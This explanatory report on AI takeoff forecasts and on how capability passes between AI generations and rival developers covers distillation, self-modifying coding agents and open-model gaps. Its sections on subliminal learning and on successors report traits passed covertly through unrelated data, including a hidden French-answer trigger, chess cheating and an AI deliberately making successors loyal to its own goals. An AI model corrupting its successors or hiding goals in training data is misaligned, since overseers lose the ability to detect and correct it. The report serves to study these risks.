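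Five days later, the AI Futures Project, the group behind "AI 2027", shortened its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from METR's figures that AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, which matches a simple calculation in which 80% of the additional 0.9 is about 0.7. They put Anthropic five months ahead of the "AI 2027" scenario. The version of the group's model by Kokotajlo, a co-author, had given a less than 4% chance of such a large effect by November. As recently as August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed.

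The November update now unanimously forecasts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. It defines this as an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human researchers, even if they were the best in the world. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Its dates for the superhuman researcher vary by method. The median is February 2027 among the model runs that match METR's estimate. Extending the recent trend in a straight line gives July or September 2027, and extending employees' reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028.

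Most of these methods agree, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because they depend heavily on the same data from one company. The researchers also couldn't settle on an explanation for why their earlier model had been so wrong. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He also reports that Christiano, long the best-known advocate of a gradual takeoff, now thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months and wants developers to pause.

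At the end of November, Google DeepMind's new chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited self-improvement with the recent leap in Gemini's capabilities, in an interview quoted by Mathur (2026) in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*. His remark was closer to Brin's view than to the company's October report. But he gave no details of how the self-improvement worked, and according to Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*, he also said that much of the improvement came from investments and decisions made six or seven months earlier. His remark may differ from the report partly because of newer models, since Google had released three more versions of Gemini 4 besides Argon. Still, the October report is better evidence until the company publishes figures to support what he said.

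The Anthropic and Google results are hard to compare because each company used its own tests and measured its progress against its own past. If Anthropic really was moving at 1.7 times the ordinary pace and a rival had no speed-up, Anthropic would gain about eight months of ordinary progress on the rival every year. Much of Anthropic's speed-up also seems not to be visible to outsiders. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz points out that the acceleration is clear only if one includes the models Anthropic has kept for internal use. Someone looking only at released models could still have argued that there had been one jump and no lasting change of pace.

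But the speed-up at Anthropic didn't leave Google behind, at least judging by released models. In August, the analysis firm SemiAnalysis dismissed Gemini and no longer counted DeepMind among the leading laboratories. By the end of November, Gemini 4 was competing with the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

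## How capability passes from an AI system to its successors

A company that leads in AI keeps its lead only if each new system starts with most of what the last one could do. How much the company gains depends on how much capability carries over without the developer having to rebuild it, and on whether outsiders could use it too.

### What a successor can inherit

Capability passes most directly through the weights. A developer can continue training a finished model on new data, so the new model starts with everything the old one learned, although further training can overwrite some of it. This normally works only if both models have the same internal layout. Models with different numbers of layers, for example, don't have matching sets of weights, so a developer who wants a larger or differently designed model usually starts again from random weights.

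Skills can also pass through training data. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of programming problem on one attempt in ten. If it makes ten attempts at each problem, it will find at least one correct solution to about 65% of them (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A test program picks out the correct solutions, and the developer trains the successor on those. The successor may then solve on its first attempt problems that its predecessor usually got wrong. Where no program can check the answers, the older model can grade them instead, but this passes on its mistakes as well as its judgement. For example, if the older model gives confident answers higher grades than correct ones, the successor will learn to sound confident.

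Developers often use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of a large model. In the simplest form, the student model trains on text that the teacher model wrote. In a richer form, it also trains on the probabilities the teacher assigned to each possible next word. After "The capital of Australia is", the text shows only "Canberra", while the probabilities might show that the teacher gave Sydney a much higher probability than Perth. A developer can always get these probabilities from its own model, but customers often get only the text.

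Finally, a successor can use its predecessor's tools, code and research notes. These include the harness, the software that lets a model run programs, edit files and keep track of a long task. Copies of a tool are exact and cost almost nothing to make. A note about a failed experiment can save the successor from repeating it, provided the note explains what went wrong.

A model trained from scratch loses whatever existed only in the old weights, such as skills its predecessor learned by trial and error that nobody turned into training examples. It can still use the old training data, test programs, code and notes. Rebuilding the rest takes chips and lengthens the generation time. But a fresh start can also remove unnoticed flaws in the old weights.

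### Genes, culture and copying

People inherit through genes and culture. The human genome has about three billion letters, each one of four, so it can hold at most about 750 megabytes. A brain has something like 100 trillion connections, far more than the genome could list, and each child has to form most of them through growth and experience. Parents don't pass on what they learned in school through their genes. Culture passes on what people learn, but mostly through language and imitation, which leave a lot out. When an experienced engineer dies, much of her sense of which designs will fail is lost, because she never managed to put it into words.

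Copying weights avoids both limits. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, about 2,700 times the size of the genome. Size isn't the same as useful knowledge, but the copy includes every skill the model has, even those nobody could describe.

The claim that AI systems pass on far more than people can is therefore right for copies and for models that continue an earlier model's training. It is weaker for a model trained from scratch, which learns mostly from text, much as people learn from books. But someone who read eight hours a day for fifty years would get through only about two billion words, while large models train on more than ten trillion words and word fragments. Much of this text is public, so rivals can train on it too. Only the leader can pass on its weights, unpublished data and internal tools.

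Human culture also has the advantage that children learn from many people, who make different mistakes and can correct one another. A single AI lineage can lack this if one model writes and grades most of its successor's training data, because few other sources can then correct that model's mistakes.

Copying weights exactly from one machine to another may also become harder, because future chips could save energy by storing them in analogue circuits that all behave slightly differently. Developers could still use distillation to transfer most of what one machine had learned to another.

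### Coding agents that modify themselves

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced these proofs with tests.

The experiment started with one coding agent, made up of the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a simple harness with two tools. In each of 80 rounds, the program chose an agent from an archive, favouring those that scored well and had few offspring. The chosen agent read the logs of its own test results, proposed an improvement and wrote it into a copy of its code. If the copy ran and could still edit code, the program added it to the archive. The agents could change their harness but not the language model's weights.

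The best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which uses several programming languages. To see what caused the improvement, Zhang and colleagues ran two weaker versions. In one, the original agent made all the modifications, so improvements to the agents never helped with later changes, and progress soon levelled off. The other kept no archive and always built on the latest working agent, so one bad change made further progress harder. In the full version, scores in the best agent's lineage fell at rounds 4 and 56 but then recovered.

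These agents did inherit useful improvements, but the improvements also worked with other models. When the researchers replaced the language model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original harness scored 19% and the evolved one 59.5%. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the scores were 23% and 33%. A company can therefore reuse its tools with a new model trained from scratch. A rival that obtained the code could use it too, so the improvements give the leader an advantage only while the code stays private.

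The experiment covers only part of recursive self-improvement. People designed the procedure for choosing parents and storing offspring, and the agents couldn't change it. *Hyperagents* (2026) goes further by letting agents edit the procedure they use to propose and apply improvements to themselves. Neither system demonstrates a loop in which each agent trains a more capable language model.

A high score may also be a poor guide to which agent will have the best descendants. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, judge an agent by its clade, a biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. If S and F are the total numbers of tests that members of the clade have passed and failed, the agent's score is

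S / (S + F).

Suppose one agent passes 12 of 20 tests and its descendants pass 20 of 80, so its clade (the agent and its descendants together) scores 32%. Another agent passes 8 of 20, but its descendants pass 44 of 80, so its clade scores 52%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually build on the second agent, although the first passes more tests itself.

Wang and colleagues compared each method's scores with how well the best descendant later did. On a set of 60 SWE-bench problems, the correlation was 0.78 for the clade score, 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's measure and 0.44 for that of a third system, SICA. These correlations are weighted toward agents with more test results. Without the weighting, the clade score's advantage is much smaller, with correlations of 0.51, 0.41 and 0.44 respectively.

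The new method's best agent solved 56.7% of the 60 problems, compared with 53.3% for the Darwin Gödel Machine. The difference is only two problems, which is weak evidence that the new agent was better. The reduction in computing time is more impressive, from 1,231 processor-hours to 517. In a longer run on all 500 problems, the method raised a stronger starting agent's score from 53.2% to 61.4%.

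If something similar holds for large AI projects, the company with the best current model may not have the most promising lineage. A follower's weaker model might have a design easier to improve. The leader could reduce this risk by developing several lineages at once, but it would have to divide its chips among them.

### Family trees of open models

Outside the laboratory, one model can have thousands of descendants with different owners. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. A developer can make a descendant by continuing a model's training (fine-tuning), attaching a small trained add-on (an adapter), storing the model's weights less precisely to save memory (quantization), or merging the model with others. Merging, which gives the descendant two or more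 parents, is much rarer than the other methods.

One of IBM's Granite models, for example, had 146 recorded descendants. Eighteen were derived directly from it, five by fine-tuning and the rest by quantization. Only two of the five fine-tuned models had descendants of their own, yet the family spanned five generations.

Laufer and colleagues compared models using the labels that developers attach to them, such as task, language and licence. Related models were much more alike than random pairs, and siblings (models derived from the same parent) resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. If changes were random, siblings would resemble each other less than they resembled their parent, so many developers are evidently changing models in the same direction.

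Many of the changes follow a clear pattern. Descendants tend to support fewer languages and drift towards English. Their licences often become more permissive than the parent's, sometimes in apparent breach of its terms. Their documentation is about half as long, and roughly 30% of it includes a note that it was generated automatically. Some of the resemblance between siblings may therefore exist only because the same software gave them the same labels.

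The study compared labels and documentation rather than weights or test scores, so it can't show how much capability the descendants inherited. It is better evidence about ownership, since it shows that when a company releases its weights, people it doesn't control build new models from them, and some ignore its licence.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A successor can also inherit traits that nobody meant to pass on. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues discovered what they called subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. In the procedure described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything else, then train a student on the numbers. The student becomes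 more likely to answer "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect when both models came from the same base model, but not when the teacher was GPT-4.1 and the student a Qwen model. Their explanation starts from the fact that related models have the same initial weights. Suppose that the teacher's training changes those weights by a small amount Δ. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. A small training step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by s = ηJᵀJΔ, where η sets the size of the step. This gives

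s · Δ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

The student's weights therefore move at least partly in the teacher's direction or at right angles to it, whatever the input is about. If the two models start with different weights, J differs between them and the guarantee no longer holds.

A few numbers seem to carry most of the signal. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), teachers with different preferences predict the same next number except at rare positions. If the student ignores those positions, most of the effect disappears.

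Later tests gave conflicting results about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it when they used LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead of all the weights, but not when they trained the whole model. The effect also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. In one test, a student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when given the same opening instructions as in training, but in only 13% when given none, compared with 9% before training.

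Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find the effect when they trained all the weights of a small model, so it isn't only a product of LoRA. They also found it between unrelated models, though it was usually much weaker. For the Pythia family of small language models, they counted how often a student ended up with a stronger preference than every comparison student, all of which had trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher:

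| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison | Median rise among those, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

The preference also passed in both directions between Pythia and OLMo, which have different designs. Transfer was more reliable when students learned from the teacher's probabilities, occurring in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. But the student then had access to the probabilities the teacher gave to animal names, even if none appeared in the text. When Tang and colleagues hid those probabilities in a test with two Pythia models of different sizes, almost none of the preference passed from the smaller to the larger.

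Most of these models were tiny by current standards. In larger models, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. These results suggest that a shared base model isn't strictly necessary for transfer but makes a big difference, at least when the student is trained only on numbers.

A model can pass on capabilities, as well as preferences such as a fondness for wolves, through training data that seems unrelated to them. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to count letters, which raised its accuracy from 27.3% to 95.2%. They then trained a student with the same base model on the teacher's answers to ordinary questions, after removing anything about counting or spelling. The student's accuracy rose to 59.8%. A Nemotron model trained on a Qwen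 teacher's answers did not pick up the skill. It scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its comparison student, but reached 80.9% when trained on counting directly.

Another teacher answered in French whenever a question contained a woman's name. Its students were trained only on numbers, but they answered 23.5% of such questions in French and never answered other questions in French. A third teacher cheated at chess, and its students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

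The students never fully matched their teachers, and Dubiński and colleagues often had to use the teacher's probabilities to get a strong effect. Without those probabilities, passing on the French habit took fifty times as many number sequences, and the effect was still weaker.

Subliminal learning is a poor way for a company to make a successor more capable, because the company could train the successor on the skill directly. It matters more for flaws, which nobody includes on purpose and which may pass to the successor even after every visible example is removed. It also suggests that a rival who trains on a leader's outputs will pick up fewer of the leader's hidden traits than the leader's own successors do.

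### Whether an AI would want a successor

All these channels assume that the older system cooperates. The legal scholar Peter Salib (2023), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that it might not. People worry about building an AI more capable than themselves because it may not share their goals. An AI has the same reason to worry about building a more capable successor, which might pursue different goals and treat it as an obstacle. *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement* challenges people who expect a runaway takeoff by arguing that if giving an AI the right goals is as hard as they think, a sensible AI won't improve itself without a guarantee that its goals will be preserved.

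According to Salib, whether an AI hesitates to improve itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger of doing so, and passing its goals on to the improved system. An AI that can improve itself before it recognises the danger may go ahead recklessly, while one that can already pass on its goals may go ahead safely. An AI with the first two abilities but not the third has a reason to stop. Salib thinks the safer orders are much more likely.

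The usual reply is that an AI could improve itself in small steps, changing one part, testing the result on a copy and going back to a backup if the copy's goals had changed. *Does the hardness of AI alignment undermine FOOM* adds that an AI could inspect itself and experiment on copies much more easily than people can. It might also accept a successor that shared only its most important goals, if the extra power made up for the loss. Some improvements, such as moving to faster hardware, needn't change its goals.

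Small steps make each change easier to check, but errors can accumulate. If each step has a 99% chance of preserving the AI's goals, the chance that they survive 100 independent steps is about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰). A backup helps only if the AI notices the change before the new version takes charge, because a version with different goals has no reason to restore the old one.

Salib's argument is a good reason to doubt that every capable AI would try to improve itself, but a weaker reason to expect a slow takeoff. Today companies decide whether to build successors, and they can retrain or replace a model that refuses to help. Competition between AIs would also make refusal less effective. If 99 of 100 systems declined to build a successor, the next generation would come from the one that didn't care about the risk or underestimated it. Hesitation could slow takeoff only if the cautious systems, or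 the people in charge of them, could stop the others.

### A flaw that every successor inherits

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord has the opposite worry, that recursive self-improvement could let a single AI with the wrong goals deliberately corrupt all later ones. In "AI 2027", Agent-4 does this when it designs a successor loyal to itself. A system that writes the training data, grades the answers and maintains the code could pass on its goals in several ways, and the subliminal-learning experiments suggest that people might not detect those goals by reading the data.

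A flaw can pass from an AI system to its successors without any deliberate plan. Zhang and colleagues note that if the tests in a self-improvement loop miss something important, such as safety, the loop could make a flaw worse with every generation. They found no harmful behaviour in their own agents, which ran in isolation and could edit only their own code. They also recorded every change so that people could trace a problem to its source.

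Such a record would help a developer go back to an ancestor from before the flaw appeared, but the developer would have to discover the flaw first. A developer can also have an unrelated model write or grade part of the training data, since hidden traits seem to pass less easily between model families. This works only if the second model doesn't have the same flaw. Two companies that built on the same open base model, or trained on each other's outputs, might not be as independent as they look.

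## How capability spreads between separate families of AI systems

Rivals can't inherit a leading developer's weights as its own later models can, but they have other ways to get much of what it has learned. They can read its research, hire its staff, download released weights, train on its models' answers, steal its weights, or reuse parts of its systems. The developer can close some of these channels much more easily than others.

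### Ideas and the people who carry them

Methods spread through published research. Competitors can read a paper the day it appears, but they still have to reproduce the method and build it into their next model, which can take months. A product can also show that an approach works, even if the developer doesn't publish the method. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without publishing the details of its training. The release showed competitors that the approach worked, so it was worth spending money to find out how. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with open weights and a paper describing its training.

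Developers can close this channel by publishing less, and they already do. Anthropic, for example, removed evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But developers still publish some results. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures on how well the company's models predict text, although he wrote in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that this would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Anthropic published its own figures two weeks later. Rivals can learn from such figures how much improvement is possible, but not how to achieve it.

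Staff who change employer bring knowledge that published papers leave out, such as which promising experiments failed. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, so one of today's leading families of AI systems began this way. A new employee can explain a method in an afternoon, but she can't legally bring the code or the data, and nobody can memorise a large dataset. Developers can slow this spread, but not stop it, with high pay, lawsuits over trade secrets, and rules that let each person see only part of the work. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, doesn't enforce contracts that forbid staff to join a competitor.

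### Released and stolen weights

When a developer openly releases a model's weights, anyone with enough chips can run the model within hours and train it further, although the weights don't come with the data or the training recipe. The newsletter Technically reports that 70% of developers who made new models from existing ones between late 2023 and March 2026 built on Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Over the same period, the share building on Meta's Llama fell from about 40% to 10%.

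A developer can close this channel by not releasing its weights, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do with their best models. Open release therefore mostly helps followers catch up with one another. A new company can start from a model a few months behind the best without paying for the work that produced it. The leader can also study that model and learn from the followers without releasing its own weights.

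A rival can steal the leader's own model. An ordinary office connection of one gigabit per second could transfer a model with a trillion weights in about four and a half hours. The thief then needs chips to run the model and has only one version, which soon becomes outdated, as happens to DeepCent in "AI 2027" after it steals Agent-2.

Good security can prevent theft, but it takes time. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic told investors in October 2026 that it had put off training a new base model for more than a month, partly to protect its weights better. The blog is sceptical, because nobody outside the company can check the original date. If the delay was real, protecting the weights noticeably shortened Anthropic's lead.

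### Learning from a rival's answers

A follower can use distillation to copy skills from any model it can query. It can start on the day the model goes on sale, but it still has to collect the model's answers and train on them.

In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which OpenAI's terms forbid. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said there was substantial evidence of this. DeepSeek later denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that its base model had trained on web pages, some of which contained text written by those models. Both accounts could be partly right, because a model can learn from a rival's answers that people have posted online, even if its developer never queried the rival's model.

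The alleged scale has grown since then. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports that in a February 2026 disclosure, Anthropic counted about 16 million exchanges between Chinese developers and its Claude models. About 13 million came from MiniMax, which concentrated on coding agents. In September, the alleged total for Alibaba alone was 151 million exchanges, aimed at software engineering and other long tasks. The developers making these accusations have a commercial interest in restricting their rivals. The number of exchanges also doesn't measure how much a rival gained, since a short question and a step in a day-long programming session may each count as one.

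According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that distillation cuts the lead of the top American developers over the Chinese ones by about 6.5 months. The think tank started from the Americans' roughly sixteenfold advantage in computing power, which past trends suggest should produce a lead of about 13 months. ChinaTalk thinks the total benefit of following is slightly larger, because a developer that waits a few months can buy the same training data and practice tasks much more cheaply. It concludes that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind without the benefits of following. There is little direct evidence of how much distillation helps, so the real figure could be quite different.

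Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to restrict distillation by hiding their models' full reasoning and looking for customers who seem to be harvesting answers. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this cuts the data distillers collect by 90–99%. Even after a 90% cut, a campaign the size of Alibaba's would collect 15 million exchanges, about as many as all the Chinese developers in the February disclosure combined. Coding is one of the hardest skills to protect, because customers have to see what a coding agent does to their files and a rival can run the resulting code to check that it works. It is also one of the most useful skills for AI research.

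### Why answers cross and weights usually don't

Any language model can train on any other model's answers because both use text. Training adjusts the student model's weights until its answers are similar to the teacher's, whatever the student's size or design. The two models don't need to store a skill in the same way. Some things don't transfer, including most of the hidden traits that pass between related models.

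Separately trained networks don't arrange their weights in a common order. Suppose two networks each have two internal units. In the first, unit 1 responds to French and unit 2 to numbers, and in the second the roles are swapped. The networks behave identically, but if a developer averages their weights, both units in the new network respond half to French and half to numbers, so it can't tell the two apart. A layer with 1,000 units can be ordered in more than 10²⁵⁰⁰ ways without changing what the network does, so two separately trained networks almost never have their units in the same order.

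Models with a recent common ancestor usually have similar internal arrangements, because further training changes the one they started with only a little. Developers can often average the weights of two such models and keep some of the skills of both. For the same reason, an adapter (a small trained add-on) that works with one model may work with its close relatives but not with unrelated models. Researchers can sometimes rearrange one network to fit another of the same shape, but this doesn't help if the designs differ.

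Exchanging model parts is therefore fast and takes few resources within a family, but is rarely possible between families. Ordinary software is the exception. The evolved harness from the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment also improved models it had not evolved with, because a harness exchanges text with its model. A leader can keep its harness private, but nearly everyone can use the code once it is public.

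### Bacteria that swap genes

AI systems can exchange source code, weights and embeddings (the lists of numbers with which a model represents words or images), so a useful change could spread through a large population of them very quickly. In this respect, AI lineages are more like bacteria than animals. Animals get nearly all their genes from their parents, but bacteria can also pick up genes from unrelated neighbours, which allows antibiotic resistance to spread from one species to another.

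The comparison with bacteria suggests that AI systems could become more alike as capability spreads between them, but also that they could diverge, because a large population that copies itself easily can quickly split into specialists for different jobs. Two strains of *E. coli*, for example, may have picked up the same resistance gene and still differ in a large share of their other genes. AI systems could similarly converge on skills that every customer wants, such as programming, and remain different in whatever depends on private data.

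The comparison with gene transfer also fits weights less well than text. A gene from one species can work in another because nearly all life uses the same genetic code, but a block of one model's weights usually won't work in an unrelated model. Written answers and program code are the closest equivalents to a transferred gene.

The main difference is that companies control access to their AI models, while no one controls whether a bacterium shares its resistance gene. A company can stop selling access to its model tomorrow. Whether AI lineages converge therefore depends on companies' decisions, which can't be predicted from the biology.

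### How far behind the followers are

Models with downloadable weights give the clearest evidence of how quickly followers catch up, because anyone can test them. To measure how far open models trail closed ones, researchers take the best open model's score and look up when a closed model first reached it, a method Dborin explains in *Prediction*. If the best open model scores 60 in early December and the first closed model to score 60 came out in September, the gap is about three months.

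Researchers have measured the gap with different tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also tracks the gap in cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives another estimate of the cybersecurity gap. *How far behind are open models?* separates public benchmarks from private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

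| Source | What it compares | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier estimate | Capabilities Index, average | 3 |
| ChinaTalk, citing Epoch AI | Chinese models against the best American ones, average | 7 |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Capabilities Index, average | 4 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | 4–7 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 |
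| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 |

The gap between open and closed models is about four months longer on private benchmarks than on public ones, which suggests that public scores overstate the ability of open models. Developers can train for a public test, either deliberately or because its questions have spread across the web. A model trained on similar questions may match last summer's best closed model on the test but do worse on unfamiliar work.

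The gap also depends on release dates, and leading developers keep their best models private for a while. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discloses how Anthropic's internal models compare with its products, and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives the scores on the company's own capability index. Fable 5.2, the best model Anthropic had released by November, scored 179.4. An internal model scored 181.8 in September, and another scored 186.3 in November. Anthropic's internal models had gained 10.5 points since August, so the 6.9-point difference between its best private and public models was equivalent to about two months of progress. ChinaTalk also adds two months for unreleased models. With that adjustment, Epoch AI's average gap since January rises from four months to about six.

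A clock-time lead is the time followers will need to reach the leader's present position, which past results can't show. A three-month gap shows only that followers have now reached a level the leader's products passed three months ago. If the leader has since found something that others can't copy, the gap will widen later.

Still, all these estimates are in months rather than years. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* gives a wider range, 6 to 18 months, and calls the gap's stability remarkable because open developers have much smaller budgets. Such a stable gap would be hard to explain if capability passed only from each model to its own successors.

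### Whether diminishing returns bring followers close

Followers might catch up even without copying the leader's models, simply because extra computing power helps less and less. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, base this argument on a formula for how a language model's loss falls as its training compute grows. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The formula is

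L(C) = 1.7 + 1070 C^(−0.155),

where C is the effective amount of computation. No amount of computation brings the loss below 1.7, and each doubling of C removes only about a tenth of what remains above that floor.

Suppose a leader and a follower both start with $1,000 of computing power. The follower spends the same amount on every later model, while the leader multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year. Both benefit from better chips, which give 1.4 times as much computation per dollar each year, and from better algorithms, which make each unit of computation go 2.8 times as far. After t years, the difference between their losses is

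1070 × [(C₀ × 3.92^t)^(−0.155) − (C₀ × 14^t)^(−0.155)].

Here C₀ is the initial computation, about 10²⁰ operations. The follower's 3.92 is 1.4 × 2.8, and the leader's 14 also includes the extra spending. The difference grows for a little over three years and then shrinks, even though the leader is spending far more by then.

This result depends on the follower getting every improvement in algorithms as soon as the leader does. The last column of the following table removes that assumption. The follower there still gets better chips but no better algorithms:

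| Years | Leader's spending relative to follower's | Difference in loss with shared algorithms | Difference in loss if the follower gets no new algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 45 times | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| 7 | 7,400 times | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 340,000 times | 0.09 | 0.49 |

After ten years the difference is more than five times as large without the leader's algorithms. The last column is an extreme case, since followers have ideas of their own. If the follower's algorithms improved half as quickly as the leader's, doubling in efficiency every 16 months instead of every eight, the difference after ten years would be about 0.21. It would still shrink eventually, because neither can get below 1.7, but a takeoff could be over long before then.

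It is also unclear whether a small difference in loss means a small difference in ability, and Kaplan's figures give reason to doubt it. According to 机器之心, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's index and GPT-4o only 127. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. The differences in score came mainly from reinforcement learning, in which a model that has already learned to predict text practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their model may not apply to this kind of training, or to contests where a slightly better player wins most of the time.

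Two systems can get similar scores on a benchmark with a maximum score but perform very differently on long tasks. If one system makes a mistake on 1% of steps and another on 2%, they score 99% and 98% on a test of single steps. On a task that needs 100 correct steps in a row, the first succeeds 37% of the time and the second 13%. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) therefore distinguishes benchmarks with a maximum score from measures with no maximum, such as the length of the tasks a system can complete.

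The argument is more convincing for people who only want to use AI. Gundlach and colleagues found that models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens (words or parts of words) scored nearly as well as the best models on a widely used test. Good AI can therefore become cheap and common while one company keeps a lead in the research that produces the next system. The singleton forecast depends on that research lead, so cheap access doesn't refute it.

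### How much a leader gains by closing the channels

If a leader stops publishing and selling access to its models, followers can't distil them and may not even know what they can do. Kokotajlo expected leading companies to do this. ChinaTalk similarly argues that if safety rules made American developers hold each model for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, so the real gap might not shrink and could even widen.

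ChinaTalk's estimates suggest that if secrecy stopped a Chinese follower from learning from American developers, the follower would be about 14 months behind instead of seven. If capability doubles every six months, the longer lag raises the leader's advantage from 2.2 times to about 5 times. If capability doubles every month, the advantage rises from 128 times to about 16,000 times. Secrecy therefore matters most during a very fast takeoff, because doubling the lead in time squares the lead in capability.

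If a lab stops publishing its research, rivals such as Google can still make progress through their own, since they have similar resources. Capability could also spread through theft or when employees change jobs. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argues that the spread of strong open models had already made it pointless to debate whether Anthropic should withhold Mythos, a model with advanced hacking skills. That seems too strong, because open models were still several months behind in cybersecurity and defenders can fix many flaws in that time, although such a lead is temporary.

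A leader that withholds its models also gives up revenue that could pay for chips and loses feedback from users. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* suggests that closed developers may pull ahead by training directly on such feedback, which smaller followers can't easily get. Selling access gives a company data that its rivals lack, but it also gives them answers to copy. The company may do best to sell a weaker model, so that rivals can copy only that one, and keep the stronger one for its own research, as OpenBrain does in "AI 2027".

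### Whether ideas leak more easily than chips

How easily capability spreads now depends largely on whether the leader's advantage comes from ideas or from computing power. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that recent growth in capability has come mostly from better algorithms. 机器之心 reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 needed fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that were the most capable available. About 30,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second could complete 10²⁶ operations in a little over three months. Many companies and governments could afford that much computing power.

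This seems to favour followers, because a person can carry an idea across a border in their head, whereas chips are heavy, expensive and easy to count, and governments can restrict their export. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) raises a concern about an arms-control plan for slowing AI, which would publish new algorithms and rely on monitoring every computer cluster large enough to use them. If strong models need less computation than people thought, smaller, unmonitored clusters could use the algorithms too. A reply notes that Anthropic's statement covers most of its models but not necessarily the best.

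However, Kaplan also calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A developer may run thousands of experiments to find a method that lets it train a model with little computation. A follower that obtains the method can skip those experiments, so a leak saves it far more computation than the final run uses. A follower that doesn't obtain it has to repeat the search with fewer chips. Progress in algorithms therefore makes secrecy more valuable to the leader and leaks more valuable to everyone else.

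Some leaked ideas are also useful only with many chips. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a design change makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations but four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A follower that tests the idea on a small model would see little benefit and might discard it, while one with a large cluster would gain nearly as much as the leader.

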